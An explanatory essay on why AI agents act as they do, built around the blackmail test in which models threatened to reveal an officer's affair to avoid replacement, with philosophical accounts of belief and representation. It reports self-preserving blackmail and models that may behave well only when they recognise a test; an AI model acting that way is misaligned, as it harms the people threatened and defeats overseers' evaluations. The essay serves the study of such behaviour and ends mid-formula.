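# Explaining an AI system's behaviour by its representations, their origins and external causes

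## Three answers to the question why an AI system acted

Explaining an AI system's behaviour means saying why it did one thing when it could have done another. This question has become more pressing since companies began to run language models as agents. A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of text. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, often through software tools, with little human direction. When an agent does something unexpected, its owners want to know why. They might explain the action by the input the system received, by its internal state, or by how its developers trained it.

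Philosophers have long argued over what counts as an explanation and when it is fair to say that something has beliefs or desires. Experiments on neural networks add evidence that is hard to get about people, because a researcher can change a few numbers inside a network and run it again on the same input.

### The blackmail test

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested sixteen leading language models, including its own model, Claude, in invented workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant named Alex at a fictional company. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), it learns from the company's email that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. In some runs the model then writes to the officer and threatens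 to reveal the affair unless he calls off the replacement. The scenario has since become a standard example, and researchers have returned to it to find out what produces this behaviour.

No real person received a threat. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) stresses that the researchers deliberately constrained the situation: they gave the models control of an email account, told them of the replacement, supplied the compromising fact and set them a goal. Anthropic said it had not seen the behaviour in actual use. An earlier version of the test, in the May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, was even more constrained. The man with the affair was an engineer, and the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025)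 reported that the scenario left the model two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail.

So the test is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. The artificial setting helps more than it hinders when explaining why an agent acted as it did, because an experimenter can rewrite one email and run the test again. Verbs such as "learns" and "reads" are used loosely here. For now, they need only mean that certain text went into the model and affected its output.

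### What runs when an agent acts

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The results for a particular input are the network's activations. The activations change with each email, and with each word in it, while the weights stay the same.

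The model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because of this randomness, the same inbox can lead to blackmail on one run and a polite reply on another.

Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as tools for opening and sending messages. The model then generates text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and runs the model again. Mechanically, the threat is generated text that the software treats as a request to send a message.

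The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token in a collection of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training uses example conversations and human rankings of its responses to make it behave like an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) liken the outcome to an author writing a character. Developers train the character to be helpful and honest, but they cannot specify its behaviour in every situation. Where they have not specified it, the model draws on what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining.

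Training influences the agent's behaviour through its weights, which stay fixed while it works. The emails in its inbox can therefore influence its behaviour only through its activations.

### The emails, the internal state, the training

One true answer to why the model threatened the officer is that it had just read that it would be replaced and that the man responsible had a secret. There was also time pressure. In a run Anthropic describes, the model's written reasoning includes the words "only 7 minutes remain".

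Another true answer concerns what the model represented as it wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it processed those stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern first became active as the model read other people's desperate-sounding messages, such as the officer begging a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its own response, and peaked as the model reasoned about the urgency of its situation and settled on blackmail. The pattern subsided when the model went back to ordinary mail.

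Readers should not infer too much from the label "desperate". Sofroniew and colleagues disclaim any conclusion about feelings, and Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, asks what it would take for such patterns even to serve the functions that emotions serve in people. Internal states other than desperation may also matter. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, patterns that researchers had labelled "fake or suspicious content" also became active on emails meant to draw Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, misaligned behaviour (conduct contrary to what the developers intend) became more common in some cases. A complete account of what the model represented would probably be long.

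A further answer cites the model's training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible explanations for the Claude 4 models' misbehaviour. Training meant to shape the model's conduct might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail; training for other skills might have had harmful side effects; or the safety training might have had a gap, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now hold the gap largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, which differs from acting as an agent with an inbox. On their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with the behaviour that pretraining makes likely for an AI in such a story. In support, they trained a model further on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none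 of them specifically about blackmail, and it misbehaved less often. The Next Web calls the training explanation "one of several true things at once", which seems about right.

### Rather than what?

These answers seem to compete only when the question is vague. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that why-questions are contrastive. People want to know why P happened rather than Q, and they often leave Q unsaid. Philosophers illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other establishments.

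Suppose someone asks why the agent wrote a threat when it had been answering routine mail a moment earlier. The emails can explain the change, but training cannot, because the weights were the same at both times.

The question may instead be why, with that inbox in front of it, the model wrote a threat rather than complying or raising the rushed timetable with management. A model that had read the same emails could have done any of these, so the answer has to come from what the model did with them. Steering experiments illustrate this by adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, leaving the inbox and the weights unchanged. Adding the "anger" pattern at moderate strength made blackmail more common. At high strength, the model exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its own leverage.

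Someone choosing between products may instead want to know why this model did it when another would not have. The steering experiments used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. This difference comes from training, and the emails can't explain it because both versions can read the same ones.

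The match between contrasts and answers is not strict. The affair also helps to explain why the model chose blackmail over pleading, since without a secret there is nothing to threaten with. The rule underneath is that a factor common to both sides of a contrast cannot explain the difference between them. (A related division, between triggering causes, which set behaviour off, and structuring causes, which arrange the system beforehand, comes from the philosophy of action.)

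Some philosophers deny that explanation is fundamentally contrastive. They hold that explaining why P happened rather than Q means explaining P and then adding something. Preferences are a problem for this view, because a man's taste for modern drama may explain why he saw a new play rather than an old one without explaining why he went out that evening at all. A compromise position treats each contrastive answer as part of one full explanation, which nobody ever gives completely. The dispute matters little for the blackmail case, because on either view the emails, the internal state and the training can all be part of the same explanation.

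Saying that the model was "only predicting the next word" doesn't explain why it produced a threat rather than a polite reply, because it produces both one token at a time. Millière and Buckner call the inference behind this popular answer the redescription fallacy. That inference ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. A complete list of the network's arithmetic doesn't explain the contrast either. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that one can trace every operation in a network and still have no intelligible answer to whether it is safe to deploy.

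### What makes something a cause

Each of the answers claims that something made a difference. The usual way to make that precise is to define causes by intervention: X is a cause of Y if changing X, with other things held fixed, would change Y or its probability. Take some invented figures for the blackmail test:

- with the replacement notice in the inbox, 30 runs in 100 end in blackmail;
- with a routine email in its place, 5 runs in 100 do.

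The effect of the notice is the difference between the two probabilities:

P(blackmail | do(notice)) − P(blackmail | do(routine email)) = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value rather than observing it. On these figures, the notice is a cause of blackmail, even though most runs with the notice do not end in blackmail and a few runs without it do.

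"Other things held fixed" means that causes of blackmail outside the path from the email through the activations must not change. The activations themselves have to change with the email, because the email affects behaviour through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the danger with a drug that does nothing, given to patients who recover because being treated encourages them. Similarly, if an experimenter deletes the replacement notice, and with it the only mention of a deadline, the drop in blackmail might be due to either change.

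The definition also distinguishes causation from correlation. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure produces both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. Similarly, the "desperate" pattern peaked as the model settled on blackmail, but that observation alone shows only a correlation. Steering tests for causation by changing the pattern directly. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate of blackmail above 22%, and adding the "calm" pattern lowered it. A general disturbance from tampering with the network would not easily explain these opposite effects.

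Interventions can also test specific hypotheses about the steps a network takes to compute its output. The Stanford group imagine a network that adds three numbers, and a hypothesis that it first adds the first two and stores the sum in a particular place. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9; given 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15. If the hypothesis is right, that place holds 4 + 5 = 9 in the second run, and copying its contents into the first run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14. This result for one pair of inputs would be evidence for the hypothesis, but establishing that the network matches it would require the predicted result for every pair.

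Absences can be causes on this definition. A gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have saved it. On some theories of causation, the failure isn't a cause, because no physical process runs from it to the plant. Kutasov and colleagues need absences to count as causes, because they largely blame something the safety training lacked.

A long-standing objection is that the definition is circular, because "changing X" is itself a causal notion. It is circular in that it couldn't explain causation to someone who had no causal concepts. But the experiment only requires knowing that an edit directly changed the inbox and nothing else, and an experimenter can know this without already knowing whether the inbox affects blackmail.

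### Predicting and justifying

Predicting behaviour requires less than explaining it. Someone who knows only that the early snapshot blackmailed in 22% of runs can forecast the next hundred runs fairly well but can't explain any of them. Miller found that people are dissatisfied with a statistical generalisation as an explanation unless they are also told what causes the generalisation. A good explanation may also predict badly. In the invented figures, the notice makes blackmail six times as likely, but the best prediction for any single run with the notice is still that no blackmail will occur.

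Justifying an action is different from explaining what caused it. Models that choose blackmail often write out reasons first, and Kutasov and colleagues reproduce an example in which the model cites its assigned goal of serving American interests and calls blackmail "an ethical gray area". The passage is a weak justification, but that does not show whether it helped cause the threat. To test that, one would alter the passage and see what the model then did.

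The word "why" adds to the confusion because it can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ball bearings are round because their designers had a purpose for that shape, while planets are round only because of physics. The emails, the activations and the training history all explain how the threat came about. The obvious "what for" answer is that the model wrote the threat to stay in service, which assumes the model had an aim of its own.

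## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

Someone who says that the model wrote its threat in order to stay in service is explaining the threat the way people explain one another's actions, by a desire (to keep running) and beliefs (that a replacement was coming, and that the officer had a secret and would give in to protect it). Philosophers call words such as "believes", "wants" and "intends" intentional vocabulary because they describe states that are about something. Dennett gave the best-known defence of using this vocabulary for machines, long before language models existed.

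### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a chess computer will do. For example, we could use them to predict whether the computer will take an undefended knight if it would lose a rook a few moves later as a result.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts the machine's move from the state of its hardware and the laws of physics, by tracing the electrical changes through it. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables for anyone to do. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

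Someone who takes the design stance towards a chess computer assumes the hardware works and predicts the computer's moves by following the program. If the program looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces left on each side, a patient opponent could do the same count by hand. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

Someone taking the intentional stance treats a chess computer as a rational player with goals (to win and to keep its pieces), constraints (the rules) and information (the position on the board), and predicts that it will make the most rational move given all three. For example, if a knight is bait and a good player would notice, they predict that the computer will leave it alone. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli describes the procedure as ranking the twenty or thirty legal moves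 from wisest to most foolish and expecting one of the top four.

This is much less work, but it fails wherever the design is less than fully rational. If the rook is lost on the fifth move and the program looks only four moves ahead, the computer will take the knight. The design stance then gives the right prediction and explains why the intentional stance's prediction was wrong. Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching between stances. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its programmer and the physical stance as its repairman.

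### When good prediction counts as belief

In 1971 Dennett argued that it was misplaced to doubt whether a computer "really" has beliefs. He had claimed only that one can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, and the predictions are the same if one calls them "Intentional whatnots" instead. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Dennett insisted that belief is still an objective matter, because whether the strategy works is a fact about the world, just as it is a fact that astrology fails to predict what people do.

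Under his rules for applying the strategy, an interpreter first ascribes to the system the beliefs it ought to have, roughly the relevant truths that its experience has made available, and the desires it ought to have, given its purpose. The interpreter then works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

In the blackmail test, the email assistant's beliefs are easy to identify from its inbox, but its desires are harder to identify. An assistant built to be helpful and honest ought to want to serve the company, and if we ascribe that desire, we would predict no blackmail. If we instead ascribe an overriding desire to stay in service, we would predict blackmail in nearly every run. The early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs, so neither desire alone gives a good prediction. One could ascribe a mixture of desires, or different desires on different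 runs, but with each refinement the explanation saves less work compared with quoting the 22% rate. Beliefs and desires are even less useful for explaining the runs in which researchers strongly amplified the "anger" pattern and the model told the whole company about the affair, since a rational blackmailer would keep the secret.

Critics have worried that interpretationism attributes beliefs to too many things. Dennett himself was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground. On his definition, as Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict what it does by assuming that it behaves rationally. Dennett can answer that this assumption yields only a handful of predictions about a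 thermostat, compared with endless ones about a person, but that makes believing a matter of degree, with no obvious place to draw a line.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, raises a related worry, that the view makes agency depend largely on the observer. List keeps Dennett's method but changes the test slightly, asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent, as the social sciences do for people. This seems an improvement, since an explanation can be wrong even when its predictions come true.

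### From "it answered my question" to a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a conclusion as strong as Dennett's without his theory of belief. They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation with a chatbot. Their argument runs:

1. Language models understand our questions and answer them. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Mental features come connected:
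   - whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean;
   - whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic;
   - whatever knows something also believes it;
   - answering is a speech act, and speech acts are actions;
   - whatever acts has intentions that shape its actions;
   - whatever has intentions has the goal of realising them;
   - whatever selects actions to reach goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.
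3. So language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions.

They leave out consciousness and treat the links in the second premise as good evidence rather than as definitions. Teachers set examinations because a correct answer usually indicates knowledge, though it doesn't guarantee it. Someone who accepts that Claude answered a question about Spain, but denies that it knows anything about Spain, has to explain why it keeps getting such questions right.

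The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people detect minds well. We almost never take a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an automaton, and they would put our accuracy at well over 99%. ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that turned users' words back into questions, fooled people only briefly, if at all. Many people have now talked to language models at length and judged that the models say and believe things, which Cappelen and Dever take as a great deal of evidence that the models do.

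But people built up this record by judging humans, dogs and refrigerators. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so accuracy in those cases is weak evidence of accuracy about a new kind of thing that produces fluent text in a different way. Cappelen and Dever reply to this objection in a footnote, saying that our detection of minds doesn't seem to depend on familiar bodies, because we readily ascribe minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But a fictional alien has a mind because its author gave it one, so the example shows that we are willing to ascribe minds widely, not whether we are right to.

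Experiments on robots support the same conclusion. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, compared how people explain the same kinds of behaviour in humans and in robots. They distinguished an agent's reasons (the beliefs and desires in the light of which it acted) from the background to those reasons, such as upbringing or programming, and from the causes of unintentional behaviour. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including reasons, though at somewhat different rates. So people readily use beliefs and desires to explain the behaviour even of machines that few would call full cognitive agents. This doesn't refute Cappelen and Dever, who rely on considered judgements after long exposure, and who could add that the participants may have been speaking loosely.

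The chain in the second premise also has a gap. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) grants that chatbots produce meaningful language but objects that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. A person who tells you that Paris is the capital of France normally intends you to believe it. If "answering" requires an intention of that sort, the first premise already assumes part of the conclusion. If it only requires producing the right words, the step from answering to intending needs a separate argument.

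### Lessons from apes

Scientists can also read too much into behaviour. In the 1970s several groups taught sign language to chimpanzees. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a compound noun. She may simply have named the water and then the bird. When Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of Nim's signing copied what the teachers had just signed.

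In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared the ape research with research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. They found that researchers in both fields ascribed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for.

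A transcript of a model writing a blackmail email is the sort of anecdote Summerfield and colleagues have in mind. It is vivid, but it can't show by itself whether the model was protecting itself or continuing a story whose ending the prompt had nearly supplied. It helps to compare it with a run that has the same inbox but no replacement notice. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence than a transcript because they compare runs that differ in one chosen respect. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that AI systems cannot scheme.

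### Judging a decision by its reasons

For some purposes it may not matter whether the ascribed beliefs are real. Zerilli argues that a belief-desire explanation is often enough for people affected by automated decisions, such as a prisoner whom a neural network has rated a high risk for parole and who wants to know whether the rating was justified. Many researchers would instead want to explain the decision by the network's actual computations.

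He argues in part that a network that takes over a human's job should in general meet the same standard of explanation as a human. When a town council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect the parks and believes the ban is necessary to do so. Residents can argue with that, and nobody demands brain scans of the councillors. An explanation of the network's behaviour must have the structure of reasons, which keeps it short and intelligible, and must track that behaviour closely enough to predict what the network would decide in other cases.

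In one hypothetical example, a parole network has learned several generalisations, including that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. If we treat these generalisations as the network's beliefs and its task of assigning risk scores as its desire, we can predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a single offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. If the network instead "believed" that Hispanic heritage indicates criminality, the prisoner would have grounds for a legal challenge without knowing any of the network's weights.

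One network distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. Saying that the network believed snow indicates a wolf is a crude description, but it is enough to reject the network's classifications as unjustified.

Zerilli accepts that some cases need more than an explanation by beliefs and desires. A network might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only this "belief" wouldn't know how to interpret it. Engineers who want to repair or improve a system also need to know how it works.

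One part of his argument has held up less well. He assumes that machine learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives, so one can take the stated goal as the real one. That was reasonable for the classifiers he had in mind, which he contrasts with a corrupt parole officer whose decisions remain obscure until someone exposes the officer's secret tie to a prisoner. But a language model that can compose a threat, and reasons for it, is more like the officer than the classifiers.

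### Category error, fiction or character

Others think that explaining an AI system's behaviour by beliefs and desires is a mistake. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense, because agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a real alternative, a conscious decision and responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that any variation in their outputs comes from randomness that developers built in. They also can't lie, because lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it.

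Rehak's argument is most persuasive on responsibility. A company that blames "the agent" for a threatening email draws attention away from its own decision to give the software an email account. But one can accept this point and reject the rest of the argument. A goal's external origin doesn't settle whether a system has that goal, since people also acquire goals from their upbringing. Whether a network contains internal representations is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by changing its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) agrees that lying requires intentions and beliefs, but treats whether advanced models have them as an open and "highly controversial" question. It suggests looking inside the models for such states or close analogues.

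People often reach Rehak's conclusion more quickly through the redescription fallacy, inferring that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else and so has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever compare this to concluding that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. They also consider repairing the argument by adding the premise that token prediction fully explains everything the system does. A sceptic who counts understanding questions as part of "everything" has conceded that the system understands them, while one who leaves understanding out has assumed the conclusion.

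A milder view treats belief talk as a useful fiction. Dennett sometimes came close to this view. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him summarising a view on which, strictly speaking, beliefs don't exist, although we can't in practice do without the word. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, applies a similar idea to chatbots. It is natural to say that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist" but thinks you wrote some paper that nobody has heard of. Saying this helps a colleague follow the rest of the conversation, and it is easier than describing which strings the model's weights dispose it to produce.

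Shanahan's earlier *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) explains why he wouldn't take such remarks literally when they are about a simple chatbot. The bare model only continues text and doesn't know that a person is asking. It at least makes sense to say that the complete dialogue system has beliefs, but a simple system can't check them against the world, for example by looking to see whether a pot is full of water. In the later paper Shanahan considers models that take in images, fetch web pages and run code. The objection is weaker for these, since an agent that can open a file can find out whether its guess about the contents was right.

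If pretending that a system has beliefs predicts its behaviour in thousands of new cases, the fiction view does not explain why. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, would also take literally scientists' claims about what models know until someone offers a better account of what the claims mean. They argue that ordinary practice gives us some reason to ascribe undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire, but they advise much more caution about consciousness.

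Shanahan has also proposed, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), that a chatbot is playing a part. In their view, the beliefs and desires belong to a character, and the model is more like an improviser who can play many characters. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If one regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, whereas a person who had thought of an object would name the same one each time. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) presents a related idea, that the model starts with no particular beliefs and the text so far narrows down the beliefs and aims of a hypothetical writer.

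The role-play reading fits the blackmail test well, since Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated its prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. This reading offers no reassurance about safety, because a threat sent in character still reaches its recipient. But if the desire to survive belongs to a character, changing the cues that call up the character should change the desire. The more stable the character is, the less effect those cues should have. If post-training has produced an assistant that keeps the same aims across nearly every prompt, it makes little difference whether one ascribes them to the character or to the model.

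### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block raised a different objection to interpretationism. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written out by its programmers. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and prints the next line. It could discuss chess, grief or the weather as well as its programmers could, but it only looks up what they wrote, and all the intelligence in its replies is theirs.

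In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the lookup machine to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence. If that is right, having beliefs must involve more than being predictable from the intentional stance, because the stance predicts the lookup machine as well as it predicts a person.

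Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible successors, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that converses well must use far less storage, so it has to work out its replies in some way. This makes conversation good evidence of inner processing in practice, though Block needed only that the machine is conceivable. Cappelen and Dever make a similar reply. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does not weaken the case against him. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, rejects Block's conclusion and holds that the right input-output architecture is enough for a mind, whatever its internal structure.

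Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not lookup machines. The models can memorise only a limited amount of text word for word, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block's worry still partly applies, since a model may answer a familiar question from memory and fail when someone rewords it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

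A model's failure at a task can also be misleading. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few chunks of text rather than as letters, so the error has more to do with how they receive the word than with an inability to count. For reasons like these, some philosophers want more than good performance as evidence that a model has beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looks for both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

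### Measuring intention from behaviour

Courts can't open up a defendant's head, and they infer intention from conduct anyway. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures that do something similar for autonomous systems. They require a model of the environment, including its element of chance, and compare what the agent did with what it could have done. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. For some outcome, let P_max be the highest probability of reaching it that any policy could achieve, P_min the lowest, and P_agent the probability under the agent's actual policy. Then:

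scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices matter to the outcome. The intention quotient runs from 0, for an agent that does all it can to avoid the outcome, to 1, for one that does all it can to bring it about.

Suppose a driverless car approaches a crossing where it might hit a pedestrian. In this invented example, the chance of a collision is 5% with the best possible driving, because the pedestrian may step out suddenly, and 85% with the worst. The scope of agency is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. If the car's policy gives a 13% chance of a collision, its intention quotient is (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.10, and a collision would look like an accident. A policy that gives a 77% chance has a quotient of 0.90, which looks like aiming at the pedestrian.

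On sheet ice the range might be only 70% to 74%. A car at 73% has a quotient of 0.75, but its scope of agency is only 0.04, so the high quotient is hardly evidence of anything. In the blackmail test, by contrast, one policy would always send a threat and another never would, so the scope of agency is 1 and the early snapshot's quotient equals its blackmail rate, 0.22.

These measures replace a vague impression with a number that people can check, and they don't require access to the system's internals. But they can't distinguish an aim from its side effects. A delivery robot that always takes the shortest route through a park may also follow a nearly optimal policy for scaring pigeons. They also can't distinguish intention from malfunction. A car whose faulty camera mistakes pedestrians for open road could score as high as one that chases pedestrians on purpose.

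In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader measure of how far a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without prompting), temporal commitment and coherence, then average the scores. A hypothetical contract-drafting assistant gets about 3.0, which puts it at the second-highest of five levels and would call for safeguards such as a lawyer's approval of key clauses. A system that never acts unprompted could get the same average, with scores of 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3. Chiappetta and Mahari say the test still needs validation and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

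### Alike on the outside

Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises Dennett's own example of systems that behave alike. Mary is a person, Ruth has a copy of Mary's design, and Sally behaves just like them but has a different design. For Dennett, all three are the same intentional system, and an explanation by beliefs and desires applies equally to each. Block would want to know how Sally works internally before applying that explanation to her.

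With AI agents, the difficulty arises even when two systems match in far fewer than all possible situations. Suppose two email assistants each go through a thousand runs of the blackmail test without writing a threat. One is disposed against threats wherever it works. The other refrains only because it recognises the invented inbox as a test. An observer could explain all thousand runs of either assistant by a desire to avoid harm or by a belief that someone is watching. The assistants would behave differently only in an inbox they took to be real. When researchers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its internal patterns for fake or suspicious content, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. This effect, which the model's ordinary test record would not have revealed, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

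## What makes an internal state a representation, and how each condition is tested

When researchers label a pattern of activations "fake or suspicious content", they imply that the pattern represents such content. But the pattern might have little to do with fakery, or it might accompany fakery without affecting what the model does. Philosophers and interpretability researchers (who study the internal workings of neural networks) have developed tests to tell these cases apart.

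The tests are easier to follow with a more ordinary example than blackmail. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. Language models usually choose the right verb in sentences like this. One hypothesis is that they do so by representing the subject's number (whether it is singular or plural).

### A loose sense and a strict one

Machine-learning engineers call almost any activity inside a network a representation. According to Millière and Buckner, activity counts if it correlates with some feature of the input or lies between one layer and the next. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that, by this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. They see no harm in this loose sense. An engineer comparing two ways of compressing images can use it without settling any philosophical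 question.

Using "representation" loosely becomes a problem when someone draws a conclusion that requires the strict sense. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) reported that as AI models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, even when one model handles text and another handles images. It suggested that the models were converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Landau and Keren reply that similar patterns of activation don't reveal what, if anything, the patterns are about. They also cite a 2026 follow-up in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental resemblance. Many of the reported similarities disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this.

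The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for the strict sense in 2023, which Yetman (2025) restates in *Representation in large language models*. A pattern of activations represents a feature if it meets all three:

- information: the pattern carries information about the feature;
- use: the system uses that information to perform its task;
- error: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the feature.

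Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle, and they call what it represents the content. In the example, the vehicle would be some pattern of activations and the content would be that the subject is plural. Harding ties representation to a particular task, such as choosing verbs. Yetman prefers not to tie it to one task, because a map of Toronto helps to explain any trip across the city, not just one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

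Some authors use a much stricter definition, on which a state is a representation only if a mind can call it up in deliberate planning or imagination. On that view, there is little point in looking for representations in a language model. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* more narrowly questions how far theories of representation carry over to systems that learn from human writing, since philosophers developed those theories for animals, which are in direct contact with the world.

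### Reading the number out

Researchers can start by testing a model's behaviour. They give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would prefer "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on such tests across a wide range of constructions.

But "keys" is also the first noun in the sentence, so a model that matched the verb to the first noun would pass too. As Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, behaviour that conforms to one rule may conform to several. A sentence such as "Beside the keys, the cabinet is" would expose a first-noun rule, but there may always be another rule to exclude, so it helps to examine the model's internal states.

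The information condition requires that the activations reduce uncertainty about the subject's number. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

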